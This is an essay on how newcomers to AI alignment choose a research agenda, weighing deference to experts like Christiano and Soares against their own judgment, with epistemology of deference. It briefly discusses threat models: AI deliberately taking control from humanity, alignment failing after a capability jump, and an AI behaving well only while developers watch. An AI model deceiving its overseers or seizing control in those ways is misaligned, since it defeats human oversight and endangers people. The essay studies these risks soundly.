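# Choosing an AI alignment research agenda: deferring to respected researchers or relying on one's own technical judgment

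## The choice, and how one researcher made it

AI alignment is the study of how to make advanced AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Much of the work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system that could do all the intellectual work humans do. Many people in the field think an AGI with the wrong goals could kill everyone. Someone who enters the field has to pick a research agenda, but the researchers whose judgment they would most like to rely on disagree about which agendas are any good.

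A research agenda is a set of problems and methods, together with a claim about how solving those problems would make advanced AI safer. Researchers who study idealised agents mathematically ask how an agent without practical limits should reason and make decisions, because they think nobody can build a safe AGI while such basic matters remain confusing. Researchers who experiment on trained models look for ways existing machine learning systems go wrong and test remedies that they hope will also work on stronger systems. Researchers call the chain of steps from a result to a lower risk its theory of change, and even a good result does little to reduce risk if a later step fails.

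An engineer who knows roughly what a bracket has to carry can test whether it is strong enough by loading it until it bends, and a colleague with an identical bracket will get about the same answer. Nobody can test an alignment agenda this way, because the system it is meant for does not exist and nobody knows much about its design. Buck Shlegeris (2020) drew a similar comparison in *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, a talk to a student group at Stanford, where he called the basic case for worrying about AI suggestive and heuristic, and not solid enough for the kind of mechanical engineering that goes into a car.

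Newcomers to an older science can rely on the judgment of its senior researchers. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a written question-and-answer session from November 2019, Shlegeris pointed out that physicists have had a long time to learn which kinds of argument go wrong, and alignment researchers have not. He wondered how anyone should work in a field where at least half the experts will think one's research direction misguided. Reading both sides helped only partly. He thought that basically nobody had written a long document answering criticisms of their own approach, and several groups relied on arguments they were reluctant to share with each other. Even full access to the arguments may not resolve much of the disagreement. One commenter in the same discussion estimated that the leaders of two rival agendas had spent more than 25 hours, perhaps more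 than 100, arguing over their merits. According to the commenter, they could by then state each other's positions fairly well but still had different agendas.

### Some terms

Deference means believing or doing something because another person judges it right, without assessing the reasons oneself. An inside view, as people in alignment use the phrase, is a conclusion reached through one's own model and arguments. Shlegeris gave the Stanford students two ways of listening to a talk that roughly match these. A listener can learn to predict what the speaker would say about a range of questions. He did this himself with Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher whose opinions he wanted to know even where he did not know the reasons for them. Or a listener can keep any single argument that holds up on its own and ignore what the speaker believes overall. He also recommended that people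 write down every step of their reasoning, including steps they accept only because other people seem smart and seem to believe them.

In forecasting, unlike in alignment, an "inside view" is an estimate built from the particulars of a case, and an "outside view" is one built from how often similar things have happened before. Shlegeris estimated when AGI might arrive using Laplace's law of succession, which here uses only the number of years people have tried and failed to build it. After 60 years of failure, the rule gives a 1 in 62 chance of success in the next year and, by his reckoning, around 40 per cent over the next 50 years. A forecaster would call that an outside view, but in the alignment sense it is part of Shlegeris's inside view, because he chose the rule and worked through the argument himself.

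An all-things-considered view is what a person believes after also giving weight to what other people believe, and it can differ greatly from their inside view. When asked what would persuade him that further work on AI safety was unnecessary, Shlegeris was not sure what evidence could convince him, on the inside view, that researchers had solved alignment. But he would stop working on it if enough people he respected thought it was solved, and he named four who would be enough: Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI.

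A worldview is a connected set of assumptions about how AI will develop and why alignment is hard, and it shapes judgments about research. Christiano and the researchers at MIRI had different worldviews. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019, Christiano was more optimistic than they were about how advanced AI would turn out for society, partly because he thought the starting estimate that any given problem will destroy a tenth of the future's value should be low. Shlegeris summarized the difference by saying that Christiano thinks the world is made more of liquids than of solids, meaning that growth curves stay smooth and the world economy will probably double in four years before it ever doubles in one. Such assumptions affect even the choice of project, because the more someone expects future AI to resemble today's machine learning, the more reason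 they have to study it.

A crux is a claim that would change a person's decision if they changed their mind about it. Cruxes depend on the person as well as the topic. One reader of the Stanford talk replied that three of Shlegeris's five cruxes would not be cruxes for them, because they expected present research to help in other ways, such as training people who could work on the problem later.

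### MIRI or Christiano

Shlegeris had left a software engineering job at a start-up to study machine learning and look for more useful work. One possible employer was MIRI, a non-profit whose staff had been writing about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) described the organisation's hope of resolving enough "fundamental confusion" to pass the understanding on before anyone built AGI. The other possibility was Christiano, who had gone from a doctorate in learning theory to alignment research at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). For a programmer, the work on offer was more theoretical at MIRI and more experimental with Christiano, though Christiano also had strong theoretical interests and explained in *AMA* that he left OpenAI largely to do more conceptual and theoretical work.

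After the talk, a student asked Shlegeris why he had trusted Soares, who ran MIRI, and not someone like Christiano. His answer began with comparative advantage, which here means being better suited to one option than another, relative to the other people who could fill each. MIRI wanted people good at functional programming (a style that builds programs out of mathematical functions) and type theory (a branch of logic that underlies some programming languages), and he was good at both. Christiano wanted people good at machine learning, and Shlegeris thought he was worse suited to that than the average software engineer. So he asked Christiano how much worse his work would be if he went to MIRI, and Christiano said "four times".

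Shlegeris then asked himself how likely different people were to be right about which alignment work mattered. He thought Yudkowsky, Soares and Christiano were all far smarter than he was. "That's two to one", he told the students, and that was how he ended up at MIRI. He said he did not think the story made him sound very virtuous.

This answer is unusually candid, and probably tidier than what happened. In a longer account two months earlier, Shlegeris said he had first tried to work out whether MIRI's research directions were good by reading what people had written online, and had done "a pretty bad job" of it. MIRI then offered him a full-time position, and Christiano offered him a month's trial at OpenAI. He took the trial, mostly to learn how Christiano and others there thought about AI. He was not great at the work, partly because he does not much like running machine learning experiments.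 At the end, the team made no offer and suggested that he learn more machine learning and reapply if he wanted to. He accepted the MIRI job after that, when working with Christiano was no longer immediately open to him. He did not tell the students whether the "four times" conversation came before or after the trial, so it is hard to know how much the two-to-one count influenced his choice.

In the earlier account, he doesn't count authorities. He wrote that he joined "without a strong inside view model of why their work made sense". His reasons were that Soares had deeply impressed him on computer science and physics, that Yudkowsky seemed very smart from his writing, and that he could help MIRI with functional programming and recruitment. In both versions, he deferred on whether the research was good and used his own judgment on whether he would be good at it. Two of his three authorities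 worked at the same organisation, which affects how much weight their number should carry.

Shlegeris kept deferring after he got the job. He told the students that he mostly did not use his own judgment on technical research. If Soares thought a direction was great, Shlegeris gave more weight to his respect for Soares, and to Soares's arguments about which kinds of technical problem would be good to solve, than to his own assessment of the problems. He respected Soares because, in the few domains where he felt able to evaluate him, such as some areas of physics, he found him exceptionally good at finding new, true answers to very general questions. Soares also said smart things when the two argued about AI safety. This is evidence of Soares's general ability, but it is weaker evidence about his judgment of alignment agendas, because Shlegeris had no independent way to check his answers there.

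He said he could not do the marking himself because he did not know what he thought about some worldview questions that bear on what kind of alignment research helps. One was takeoff, or whether AI will go from modest to overwhelming capability gradually or in a jump. When he talked to Christiano, he felt persuaded that it would be gradual, and when he talked to people at MIRI, he felt somewhat persuaded that it would be fast.

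By January 2020 he had moved towards Christiano's view of the world "in a lot of ways". He stayed at MIRI anyway, and said that comparative advantage kept him there. He now relied mostly on that reason, because the other of his two original reasons had lost much of its force. He was uneasy about this. In the question-and-answer session he said he sometimes thought that he had an advantage at helping MIRI and no quick way to change his confidence in its research, so he should stop worrying and do as much as he could. At other times he thought that he didn't know whether the research directions were good, so perhaps he should spend more time finding out. He suspected that whichever way things turned out, he would later feel like an idiot for not having seen it sooner.

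He eventually left. According to his Redwood Research staff profile, *Buck Shlegeris*, he has worked on empirical alignment there since mid-2021 and is now its chief executive. This is much closer to the kind of work he once thought he was poorly suited to.

### The five cruxes

Most of *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* addressed the wider question of whether he should be doing alignment research at all. He broke his case into five claims and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, so the probabilities can be multiplied. The last column gives the running product.

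| Claim | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI would be a big deal if it appeared in a world like this one | 95% | 95% |
| AGI could plausibly come within 50 years, and before anything else that changes the world as much | 60% | 57% |
| Thinking ahead about AGI can do good | 70% | 40% |
| People will put good alignment solutions to use | 70% | 28% |
| His own research is the good kind | 50% | 14% |

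Shlegeris treated these numbers as rough. He thought the third was closer to a discount than a probability, because it reflected how much less early work achieves than later work. He added afterwards that 14 per cent was somewhat lower than his actual enthusiasm for his job. The figure was his estimate that all five claims hold, not the chance that his work averts a disaster. The two are easy to confuse. One reader found 14 per cent surprisingly high, and put the chance that any one person's safety work does good at under 1 per cent.

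His lowest estimate is for the claim about his own research, and it alone halves the total. He also argued least for that claim. He told the students why thinking ahead might not help. People designing a spaceship to Mars will remember to pack food without outside help, so perhaps AI developers will solve their own problems too. He gave two replies. First, researchers can already work on easier versions of the problem, such as how to do anything safe and useful with an infinitely fast computer, and if they cannot solve those they will not solve the real one. Second, programmers who want a secure operating system do much better if they plan for security from the start. He put the chance that developers would use a solution above one half if an aligned system cost only 10 per cent more and someone could understand in a day why it was aligned. He worried much more about a solution that took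 an extra three years.

He covered the fifth claim in a few sentences, saying that his work related to things people have to figure out ahead of time and that he could not discuss it in detail because MIRI did not disclose its research by default. A student asked whether MIRI chose its projects by this kind of reasoning, and he said no. He used it when considering a different job, such as building up the effective altruism movement, but relied on Soares when choosing between technical directions.

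Newcomers and the people who advise them have given four main answers to this problem. One is to defer to researchers with more knowledge and experience. Another is to form an inside view and work on what one's own arguments support. A third is to combine the two, giving other people's opinions weight in some decisions and relying on one's own model in others. The last is to choose by personal fit, on the grounds that people can often judge where they would do good work long before they can judge which agenda is right.

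## What researchers disagree about when they disagree about useful work

Shlegeris did not trust himself to rank MIRI's research against Christiano's, partly because he had not made up his mind about how AI takeoff would unfold. He could not have answered that question by checking proofs or rerunning experiments. Researchers who agree that a result is correct often disagree about whether it makes anyone safer, because they expect different things from future AI systems and the companies that build them.

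Two posts from the summer of 2022 show this. Christiano's (2022) *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* responded to Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect disaster with 19 points of agreement and more than 20 of disagreement. About three weeks later, Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, went through other people's agendas one at a time and explained why he thought most did not address the central difficulty.

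Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity, and that the world may respond badly even if everyone sees the danger. He also agreed that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, because people drift towards tractable problems. But he expects AI systems to improve step by step, so that researchers can learn from failures in weaker systems and get real help from AI before any system can overpower them. Soares and Yudkowsky expect that at some point a system will quickly become dangerously capable in many new domains, and that its good behaviour will not extend to those domains. MIRI's researchers differ among themselves, but people associate this view with the organisation.

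### Will dangerous systems resemble today's?

If the first dangerous AI is a larger version of a current language model, experiments on current models are close to experiments on that AI itself. If it works in some other way, much of what researchers learn from those experiments will go out of date, and they would do better to study what all intelligent systems have in common.

Shlegeris's argument from easier versions of the problem is meant to work even for someone who has no idea what AGI will look like. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* he imagined owning an infinitely fast computer on a USB stick. Its owner could run the usual machine learning algorithms on it, so using it safely cannot be harder than using a machine learning system safely. Yet he did not know how to get it to design a drug for a particular disease, and he was only "relatively optimistic" that he could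 safely use it to make a million dollars on the stock market. He also imagined a less extreme case, an ideal neural network that learns any pattern from labelled examples, and thought nobody knew how to do safe things with that either.

He then went further and said that a safety method should never rely on specific facts about how machine learning works, because those facts may stop holding as systems get smarter. If a researcher sets those facts aside, machine learning looks much like the ideal network in the exercise, and there is little reason to study it closely. He still thought safety researchers should know some machine learning, just as a student of abstract algebra should learn ten examples of a group, because a concrete example can show that a grand theory is false. He was 50–50 on whether he should spend more or less time on it himself.

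This argument does not show that the idealised problem is the quickest place to start. If the idealised problem is easier than the real one and nobody has solved it, then nobody has solved the real one either. But someone who found a safe way to use actual machine learning systems would have solved both.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, objected that safety engineering usually depends on small details that idealised problems leave out and that engineers cannot learn until they have the design. He also doubted that anyone in 2010 could have said much that would help align the systems of 2020, and he knew of no real system that was safe because of extensive abstract reasoning beforehand. Computer security, Shlegeris's analogy, came closest, but Barnett thought that people could have worked out the mathematics while developing the computers, and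 that most break-ins do not come from conceptual mistakes.

The theorist John Wentworth gives a different reason for starting with theory in *The Plan*. He agrees that engineering usually advances by iteration, but he thinks alignment researchers do not yet know what to measure. They can invent a stand-in for alignment and improve their scores on it, but that would not solve alignment, just as improving the range of gliders would not get anyone to the moon. One of his examples is modularity, the tendency of trained networks and living things to fall into fairly separate parts. A researcher could score many trained networks for modularity and fit a curve to the results. The curve would probably do well until someone built a network unlike those in the sample, but an explanation of why modularity arises could cover that network too.

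Wentworth does not rank MIRI's work highly. He thinks MIRI mostly asked how to design an AGI with certain desirable properties, when it should have asked how agents work in general, including bacteria, markets and cats. He also cares unusually little about timing. He guessed that AGI was 10 to 15 years away, and said he would change strategy only when 18 to 24 months remained.

The more a researcher expects dangerous systems to resemble current models, the more reason they have to experiment on those models rather than work on theory. But a theorist with Wentworth's views could still turn down a job at MIRI.

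### Will progress be smooth or abrupt?

Christiano's case for smooth progress, as Shlegeris told it to the Stanford students, begins with economic history. World output has doubled roughly every 20 years for the past century or two. Before the Industrial Revolution, a doubling took a couple of hundred years. Christiano would be very surprised if growth sped up by a large factor all at once, and he distrusts any story about AI in which it does. He reasons about revenue the same way, and expects a year in which AGI is worth half a trillion dollars before the year in which it is worth a trillion.

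The strength of this argument depends on how big a step counts as surprising. Going from a 20-year doubling directly to a one-year doubling would be a twentyfold change. If a four-year doubling comes in between, as Christiano expects, the change splits into a fivefold step and a fourfold one. According to Shlegeris, Christiano would find even a halving of the doubling time surprising. But Shlegeris later added a note, crediting Daniel Kokotajlo, that the Industrial Revolution had cut the doubling time from 600 years to 200. So a threefold step has happened before, and the steps in Christiano's own forecast are larger.

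Shlegeris was less inclined than Christiano to take this kind of argument seriously. He thought Christiano relied too much on fitting smooth curves, but he offered no calculation of his own. A student suggested that the most important events tend to be surprising. This is a fair worry about any forecast based on past trends, but it does not help researchers decide which surprise to prepare for.

Smooth progress can also be very fast. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano expects the world to go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable within years, and sees a real chance that this takes only months. He expects AI systems to do research and development much as humans do, and to get gradually better at it. He rejects the idea of a threshold at which AI becomes "smart enough to improve itself" and everything changes.

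Someone who expects this should value research on each new generation of models, and methods that use AI to do alignment research. Christiano thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can also greatly speed up alignment research. Early work then matters less, because later researchers will have better tools and more relevant systems to study. Shlegeris thought many safety researchers would consider a year of research in the year of AGI five or ten times more important than a year of research now. Discounting current research this way makes sense only if researchers will have time to do much shortly before AGI. If AI capabilities jump suddenly, researchers will have to do most of the useful work before the jump, and agendas that need many rounds of trial and error become much less appealing.

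### Do methods tested on weaker systems carry over to stronger ones?

Soares thinks many will not, mainly because of an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection shaped humans to pass on their genes, and for a long time their instincts served that end fairly well. Then human abilities grew quickly, mostly through culture rather than genes, and humans invented birth control. Soares expects a similar "sharp left turn" in AI, in which a system's abilities extend far beyond its training but its alignment does not.

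He judged each agenda by whether it would help with a system that had already taken the turn. Four of his verdicts show how he applied this test.

| Agenda | Idea | Soares's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truthful AI (Owen Cotton-Barratt) | Train AI to be truthful, then ask whether it is plotting anything | Nobody has shown why truthfulness would survive the turn better than any other goal |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Train a second system to report what the first one knows | The reporter stops understanding the first system, or takes the turn too and needs aligning itself |
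| AI services (Eric Drexler) | Split AI into narrow services, none of which pursues goals of its own | The services are too weak to matter, or one of them contains the whole problem |
| Natural abstractions (Wentworth) | Find a common format for concepts and use it to read an AGI's concepts | It attacks the real problem, though it may well fail |

Soares wrote both sides of these exchanges himself and warned that he was probably misunderstanding the proposals in important ways. The table still shows that he judges an agenda by whether its success would solve the part of the problem he cares about. He praised Wentworth's agenda on that basis, though he thought one of its central guesses was wrong. He placed others lower because he thought even complete success would leave that part unsolved.

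Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he argues that they can still learn beforehand. Researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures, unmet standards for interpretability, and open theoretical questions, and he thinks they can make progress on all of these in the ordinary way. He also sees no reason why alignment would have to survive one enormous leap from low to high intelligence, since developers can keep training a system as its intelligence rises. He prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He thinks humans carefully bred for friendliness would quite likely stay friendly through the present range of human behaviour, and that the method might fail only far beyond human ability.

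The two sides also disagree about deception. Yudkowsky argued that a capable AI may deliberately behave well while its developers are watching, so that they do not see other problems coming. Christiano answered that researchers can study this behaviour in advance. He wrote that everyone dies anyway if they never solve it, but that solving it would let them study the other problems.

Much of this disagreement depends on where an AI's new abilities come from. If they come from training, each step that makes the system more capable also gives its developers a chance to correct its aims. Soares expects many of the gains to come from elsewhere, just as much of what humans know is in textbooks rather than in their genes, and he sees no similar process that would improve the AI's aims. In 2022 neither man could point to a system that had gone through such a change, so each was mostly arguing from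 analogy.

If methods carry over, then interpretability, methods of supervising AI, and experiments with deceptive models all become more valuable. If they don't, those agendas are useful mainly as support for some other plan, and the most valuable work is on how to point a very capable system at any chosen goal. Soares thinks nobody has any idea how to make a powerful AI reliably pursue even a simple goal, such as filling the universe with as much diamond as possible.

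### Must research solve the problem to count?

Soares and Christiano both mainly discussed whether research would help solve the technical problem. Rohin Shah, who summarized new work for the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought this left out a lot. He was the reader who told Shlegeris that three of Shlegeris's five cruxes would not be cruxes for him.

Shah listed other ways research could help. It trains people to find solutions later, when they know more about what powerful systems look like. It also establishes safety researchers as the people to consult, which matters because a solution is no use if developers ignore it. And by showing which designs are risky, it can make developers less likely to choose them, even if nobody has solved alignment. Shah could therefore think his work worth doing while doubting that technical problems can be solved in advance, that his own research would solve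 them, or that developers would use the solutions. His view still depended on the importance of AGI and the chance that it would arrive fairly soon.

Shlegeris agreed that these benefits were plausible and important. He also noticed that people who care most about building a research community tend to do different research from his. A community can last longer than a technical result stays relevant, but his own hopes mostly depended on AGI arriving within 50 years, because he thought it very hard to affect a single event further off than that.

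Shah thinks work is more useful if it is public, easy to teach and respectable to machine learning researchers outside the field. Secret research is at a disadvantage because outsiders can neither learn from it nor credit the people who did it. MIRI's policy of not disclosing results by default is a serious drawback if the aim is to build a field, but a minor one if the only aim is to have the right answer ready in time. Shlegeris mentioned people who blamed MIRI for putting their machine learning colleagues off AI safety altogether, and he took the concern seriously.

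The funder Coefficient Giving has committed substantial resources to this broader idea of usefulness. One of its three major teams on AI risk, with 11 staff, works on building up the people and organisations in the field. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, written by a member of the funder's staff, argues that this work has been and still is extremely impactful, and that people in AI safety are less excited about it than they should be. The writer is recommending a kind of work that their employer funds, but the example does show that someone in the field can get support for research whose main product is better researchers.

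Newcomers risk overcounting these benefits, because almost any competent project trains someone. The benefits help them choose between agendas only if they ask what skills a particular project will teach and who will notice the results.

### Will developers adopt what researchers find?

Shlegeris expected people at DeepMind and OpenAI to use a cheap alignment solution because he believed them when they told him they did not want to kill everyone. He worried about costlier solutions, and gave an example in which an unaligned AI costs $10 billion, an aligned one costs $100 billion, and both prices halve every year.

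The aligned system always costs ten times as much as the unaligned one, but its price falls to $10 billion after halving log₂(10) times, or about 3.3 times. A developer who cannot afford more than $10 billion would therefore have to wait over three years after the unaligned system came within reach, and would need everyone else to wait too. Otherwise, someone would have to pay ten times as much for the aligned system. Shlegeris thought a delay of about three years was likely, and doubted that careful developers would have that much of a lead.

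One student pointed out that almost any software company will promise good security and then not deliver it. Neel Nanda, who later worked on interpretability, made a similar objection in the comments and added that companies would be least likely to spend money on subtle or speculative problems. Developers will probably fix obvious problems themselves, so outside alignment research adds most when the problem is subtle, but those are also the cases where developers may ignore it.

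Shlegeris's reply to another commenter shows how this depends on the speed of progress. If AI improves continuously, weaker systems may do visible but limited damage, and people can put more effort into alignment before stronger ones arrive. This does not fully reassure Christiano, who thinks companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late.

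Anyone who doubts that developers will adopt expensive methods has reason to favour ones that fit into ordinary training and add little cost. Research on regulation and work that makes a danger obvious to a sceptical executive also look better to them. An agenda that requires an entirely new way of building AI looks much worse, even if its theory is sound.

### One interpretability project under two worldviews

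Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing by examining its internals. Suppose a small team spends two years building a tool that detects when a language model is about to give an answer it internally represents as false, and the tool works on every model the team can test.

On Christiano's worldview this is straightforwardly useful. The tool may work less well on the next, somewhat more capable model, but the team will see that and can repair it, perhaps with help from AI. A developer can use the tool to study deception before deception is catastrophic. Partial success is still worthwhile, because many people are each reducing the risk a little. In his interview with AI Impacts, Christiano guessed that very good work might cut the risk from misaligned AI, narrowly defined, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, and that one extra person could easily contribute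 a thousandth of that change. This is 0.001 × 0.05, or a 1 in 20,000 chance of averting the catastrophe, which he called a good deal.

Soares names three things that would have to be true for interpretability to solve the hard part of the problem:

- The tools still work on fairly difficult concepts in an AGI that has taken the sharp left turn.
- That AGI happens to have a design which makes it especially easy to aim at a chosen concept.
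- The tools give people such a deep understanding of it that they can actually do the aiming.

Soares is sceptical of all three conditions and gives no probabilities. If someone put each at 20 per cent, assuming the ones before it held, the chance of all three would be 0.8 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be 12.5 per cent. Those are chances for the whole field of interpretability, and the team can claim only a small share. Its good results on current models don't help much, because the first condition is about a system whose concepts may be quite unlike theirs. Soares compares this to scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The scans make sense for a long time, but stop making sense once the animals invent language and abstract mathematics.

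Yet Soares would be glad to see the tool built. He strongly endorses putting more effort into interpretability, and expects it to make some other plan work better. Christiano thinks interpretability is hard and that many people are too optimistic about it. If the team asked both men whether to go ahead, they might well say yes. They would be more likely to disagree if a team member asked whether to leave for an agenda like Wentworth's. Wentworth also wants better interpretability tools, but expects to get them by first understanding abstraction in general.

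Some of what the project produces is valuable under either worldview. If the team trains several good researchers, Shah would count that as valuable even if the tool turns out to be useless. People are also more likely to adopt a tool that is cheap to run, whether or not AI takes a sharp left turn.

### Seventeen interviews

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) asked 17 AI safety experts how they expected advanced AI to arrive, what might go wrong and what would help. He held the interviews between March 2023 and February 2024, when GPT-4 was a state-of-the-art model, so they reflect an earlier period in the field. He used a standard list of questions, which he adjusted along the way, and asked people to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others. He looked for people who were senior, easy to reach, and varied in opinion and background.

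| Topic | What respondents thought |
| --- | --- |
| The first human-level AI will be roughly a current language model with improvements | 7 yes, 4 no |
| Once AI can do AI research, progress will become extremely fast | 4 likely, 1 unlikely |
| Misaligned AI could take over | 7 accepted the story to some degree, 2 disagreed |
| Technical solutions could help prevent catastrophe | 8 emphasised this |
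| Regulation could help prevent catastrophe | 7 emphasised this, 2 were unenthusiastic |
| Interpretability by reverse-engineering networks is among the most promising directions | 6 for, 2 against |
| Testing models from the outside is among the most promising directions | 4 for |
| The field has relied too much on theoretical argument | 9 said so |

The rows do not add up to 17 because McLean did not cover every topic in every interview. Someone missing from a count may have agreed, disagreed or never discussed the topic. A bigger problem is that no one from MIRI took part. McLean invited some of its staff, but none was available, and he interviewed nobody with similar views. The nine complaints about theory therefore come from a group without the people most likely to defend it. Even so, four of the five people who discussed a very fast takeoff thought it likely, so that expectation is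 not unique to MIRI.

The respondents' reasons are more useful than the totals. Two of the seven who expected human-level AI to resemble current language models thought researchers should concentrate on that possibility regardless of how likely it was, because nobody can experiment on a kind of system that does not exist yet. Daniel Filan was warier of extrapolating from the latest success. He remembered when many people expected general intelligence to develop from AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, and thought language models might be a similar case.

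Even people who agreed that interpretability could be valuable disagreed about how much of it to do. Ajeya Cotra wanted relatively more effort on testing models from the outside. She thought this could get developers perhaps 85 per cent of what they need, while interpretability would need breakthroughs that might not come in time. Evan Hubinger thought only interpretability could rule out deception, because researchers do not know how a change in training affects the chance of getting a deceptive model. Someone choosing between the two agendas would have to judge how much time is left and whether 85 per cent is enough.

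Hubinger also defended MIRI's older theoretical work. He said that when MIRI did much of it, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. By the time McLean interviewed him, he thought the best work was all empirical. He attributed the change to better models and said empirical research had looked much less promising three or four years earlier.

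## The case for deferring to those who know more

Soares and Christiano have thought about alignment for years, know each other's arguments well, and still disagree about which research will help. Someone who reads about the subject for a few months and then sides with Soares is in effect claiming to see something that Christiano has missed. The newcomer is more likely to have missed something. So perhaps newcomers should spend less time judging the arguments and more time finding out what the best-informed people believe.

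### Most knowledge rests on trust

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig listed things he believed without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could have looked into any one of them, but not all of them in one lifetime. He probably couldn't have understood the evidence for some. He had struggled with first-year calculus, and doubted he could follow the evidence for relativity however hard he worked.

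Hardwig argues that such beliefs are still rational because one person can have good reasons to think that another person has good reasons. A patient who knows nothing about hearts and couldn't understand the test results can still have grounds for thinking that a cardiologist has made the necessary inquiries. If beliefs held on such grounds were irrational, Hardwig argues, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, because each of them could check a smaller share of what was known.

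He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient who reads up on a condition and then overrules the cardiologist has replaced a well-informed judgment with a worse one. The patient can raise objections, but only someone with the cardiologist's training can tell whether those objections are sound. So the patient may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems convincing.

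Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 99-author physics paper on short-lived "charmed" particles. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. Many of the authors would not have known where a given number in the paper came from. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result had required it.

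Alignment researchers also rely on each other's proofs and experiments, but a newcomer who defers on the choice of agenda is trusting someone's judgment about what will matter. Hardwig thinks experts are less likely to be wrong whenever sustained inquiry is both necessary and effective for answering a question. Alignment surely requires sustained inquiry, but as long as nobody can test an agenda, it is much less clear that this inquiry has been effective.

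Hardwig also grants that when the best experts disagree, a layperson has no method for deciding between them. The layperson must suspend belief or, if that is impossible, choose on an "admittedly nonrational basis". He still thinks patients given two conflicting diagnoses should not diagnose themselves. But a newcomer to alignment who suspends belief about the agendas has to choose something to work on anyway.

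### Lewis's argument for modesty

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that, in a disagreement, a person should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally capable person, and should give more weight to people who know more. Lewis was writing for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and for the overlapping rationalist community.

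Lewis's argument starts with two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They have told each other everything they noticed about a particular tree. Adam thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it is an oak, while Beatrice thinks the chance is 40 per cent. An outsider who knows only this has no reason to favour either of them, and should say 60. Lewis thinks that Adam and Beatrice should also say 60. Adam finds the leaf shapes convincing and Beatrice doesn't, but he has no more reason to think that she is misreading them than that he is.

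Lewis argues that the 80 per cent already takes the leaves into account, so Adam isn't throwing away what he knows about them, even if he feels that he is. If he takes the average and then moves it back towards oak because of the leaves, he counts them twice.

Lewis admits that simple averaging isn't exactly the right rule, and gives an example from Hal Finney. Two people each see a different one of two tossed coins, and both see heads. Each reports a 50 per cent chance that both coins are heads. The average is 50 per cent, but once they hear each other's reports they can both be certain that both coins are heads, because anyone who had seen tails would have reported zero. To combine opinions properly, people need to know what evidence each opinion is based on and how much of it overlaps.

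Averaging helps more in larger groups. If people guess independently and their errors scatter evenly around the truth, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses. Averaging ten guesses cuts the error by a factor of about three, and averaging a hundred cuts it by a factor of ten.

Most newcomers to alignment know less than Christiano, so they should not give their own views the same weight as his. Lewis would have them move most of the way towards Christiano's view. In extreme cases their own opinion adds nothing, like a sundial to someone who can see an atomic clock.

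Lewis brings these points together with a story about perfect reasoners who all agree until they wake up one morning with various biases and gaps in their knowledge. They now disagree, and none can remember what they used to believe. It would be odd for each to assume that their new opinion was the one they had all shared. They would do better to look at how their opinions were distributed, correct for any biases they could identify, and check whether those who had kept more of their abilities tended toward one opinion. Lewis thinks real people should do the same, because they also fall short of perfect reasoning in different ways.

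In practice, Lewis recommends finding the group of people best placed to answer a question, believing them if they agree, and having little confidence in any answer if they don't. The note *Epistemic deference* points out that someone who defers to a single person can still be immodest in Lewis's sense. Shlegeris, for example, was deferring when he relied on Soares to choose technical directions, but he wasn't averaging the views of the field.

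A newcomer may still feel sure they have found a decisive argument. Lewis compares this to a student who learns in introductory economics why minimum wages must hurt low-paid workers, then discovers that economists disagree about it. The economists surely know the introductory argument, so they probably know something else too. Similarly, anyone who thinks of a quick refutation of Soares's analogy with human evolution should expect that Soares has already heard it. If the argument really is new, Lewis advises showing it to the experts and seeing whether they change their minds.

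A modest person should also, apparently, reject modesty, because Lewis finds that only a minority of epistemologists hold views like his. He has no full answer to this, but he notes that many theories run into trouble when applied to themselves, and asks for an exception for beliefs about modesty. He admits the exception is inelegant, but someone could accept his advice about alignment without settling the problem.

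### Should an expert's judgment replace one's own reasons?

Lewis gives a person's own opinion at least some weight. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski goes further in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), a summary of her book *Epistemic Authority*. She holds that an authority's belief gives people a reason that replaces their other reasons and "is not simply added to them". They still remember their old reasons but stop counting them. In the book, she adds that they should be ready to follow the authority either way. If the authority had believed the opposite, they would have had reason to believe that instead.

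There is a good argument, which Zagzebski takes from Joseph Raz's work on political authority, for replacing your own judgment with an authority's instead of weighing the two. It applies only if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working it out yourself. Suppose an expert is right more often than you are, and you weigh their opinion against your own. When you end up agreeing, you are wrong as often as the expert, but when you overrule them, you are wrong as often as you would be on your own. You can therefore match the expert's accuracy only by never overruling them.

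Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise. People try to predict each flash and say green about 75 per cent of the time, so they are right about 62 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Rats always choose green and are right 75 per cent of the time.

Jennifer Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, thinks this doesn't show that people need to replace their own reasons with the expert's view. They could keep their reasons, give the expert's view enough weight to always outweigh them, and do just as well as the rats. They could do better still by following the expert except when they were certain the expert was wrong, which they would need their own reasons to judge.

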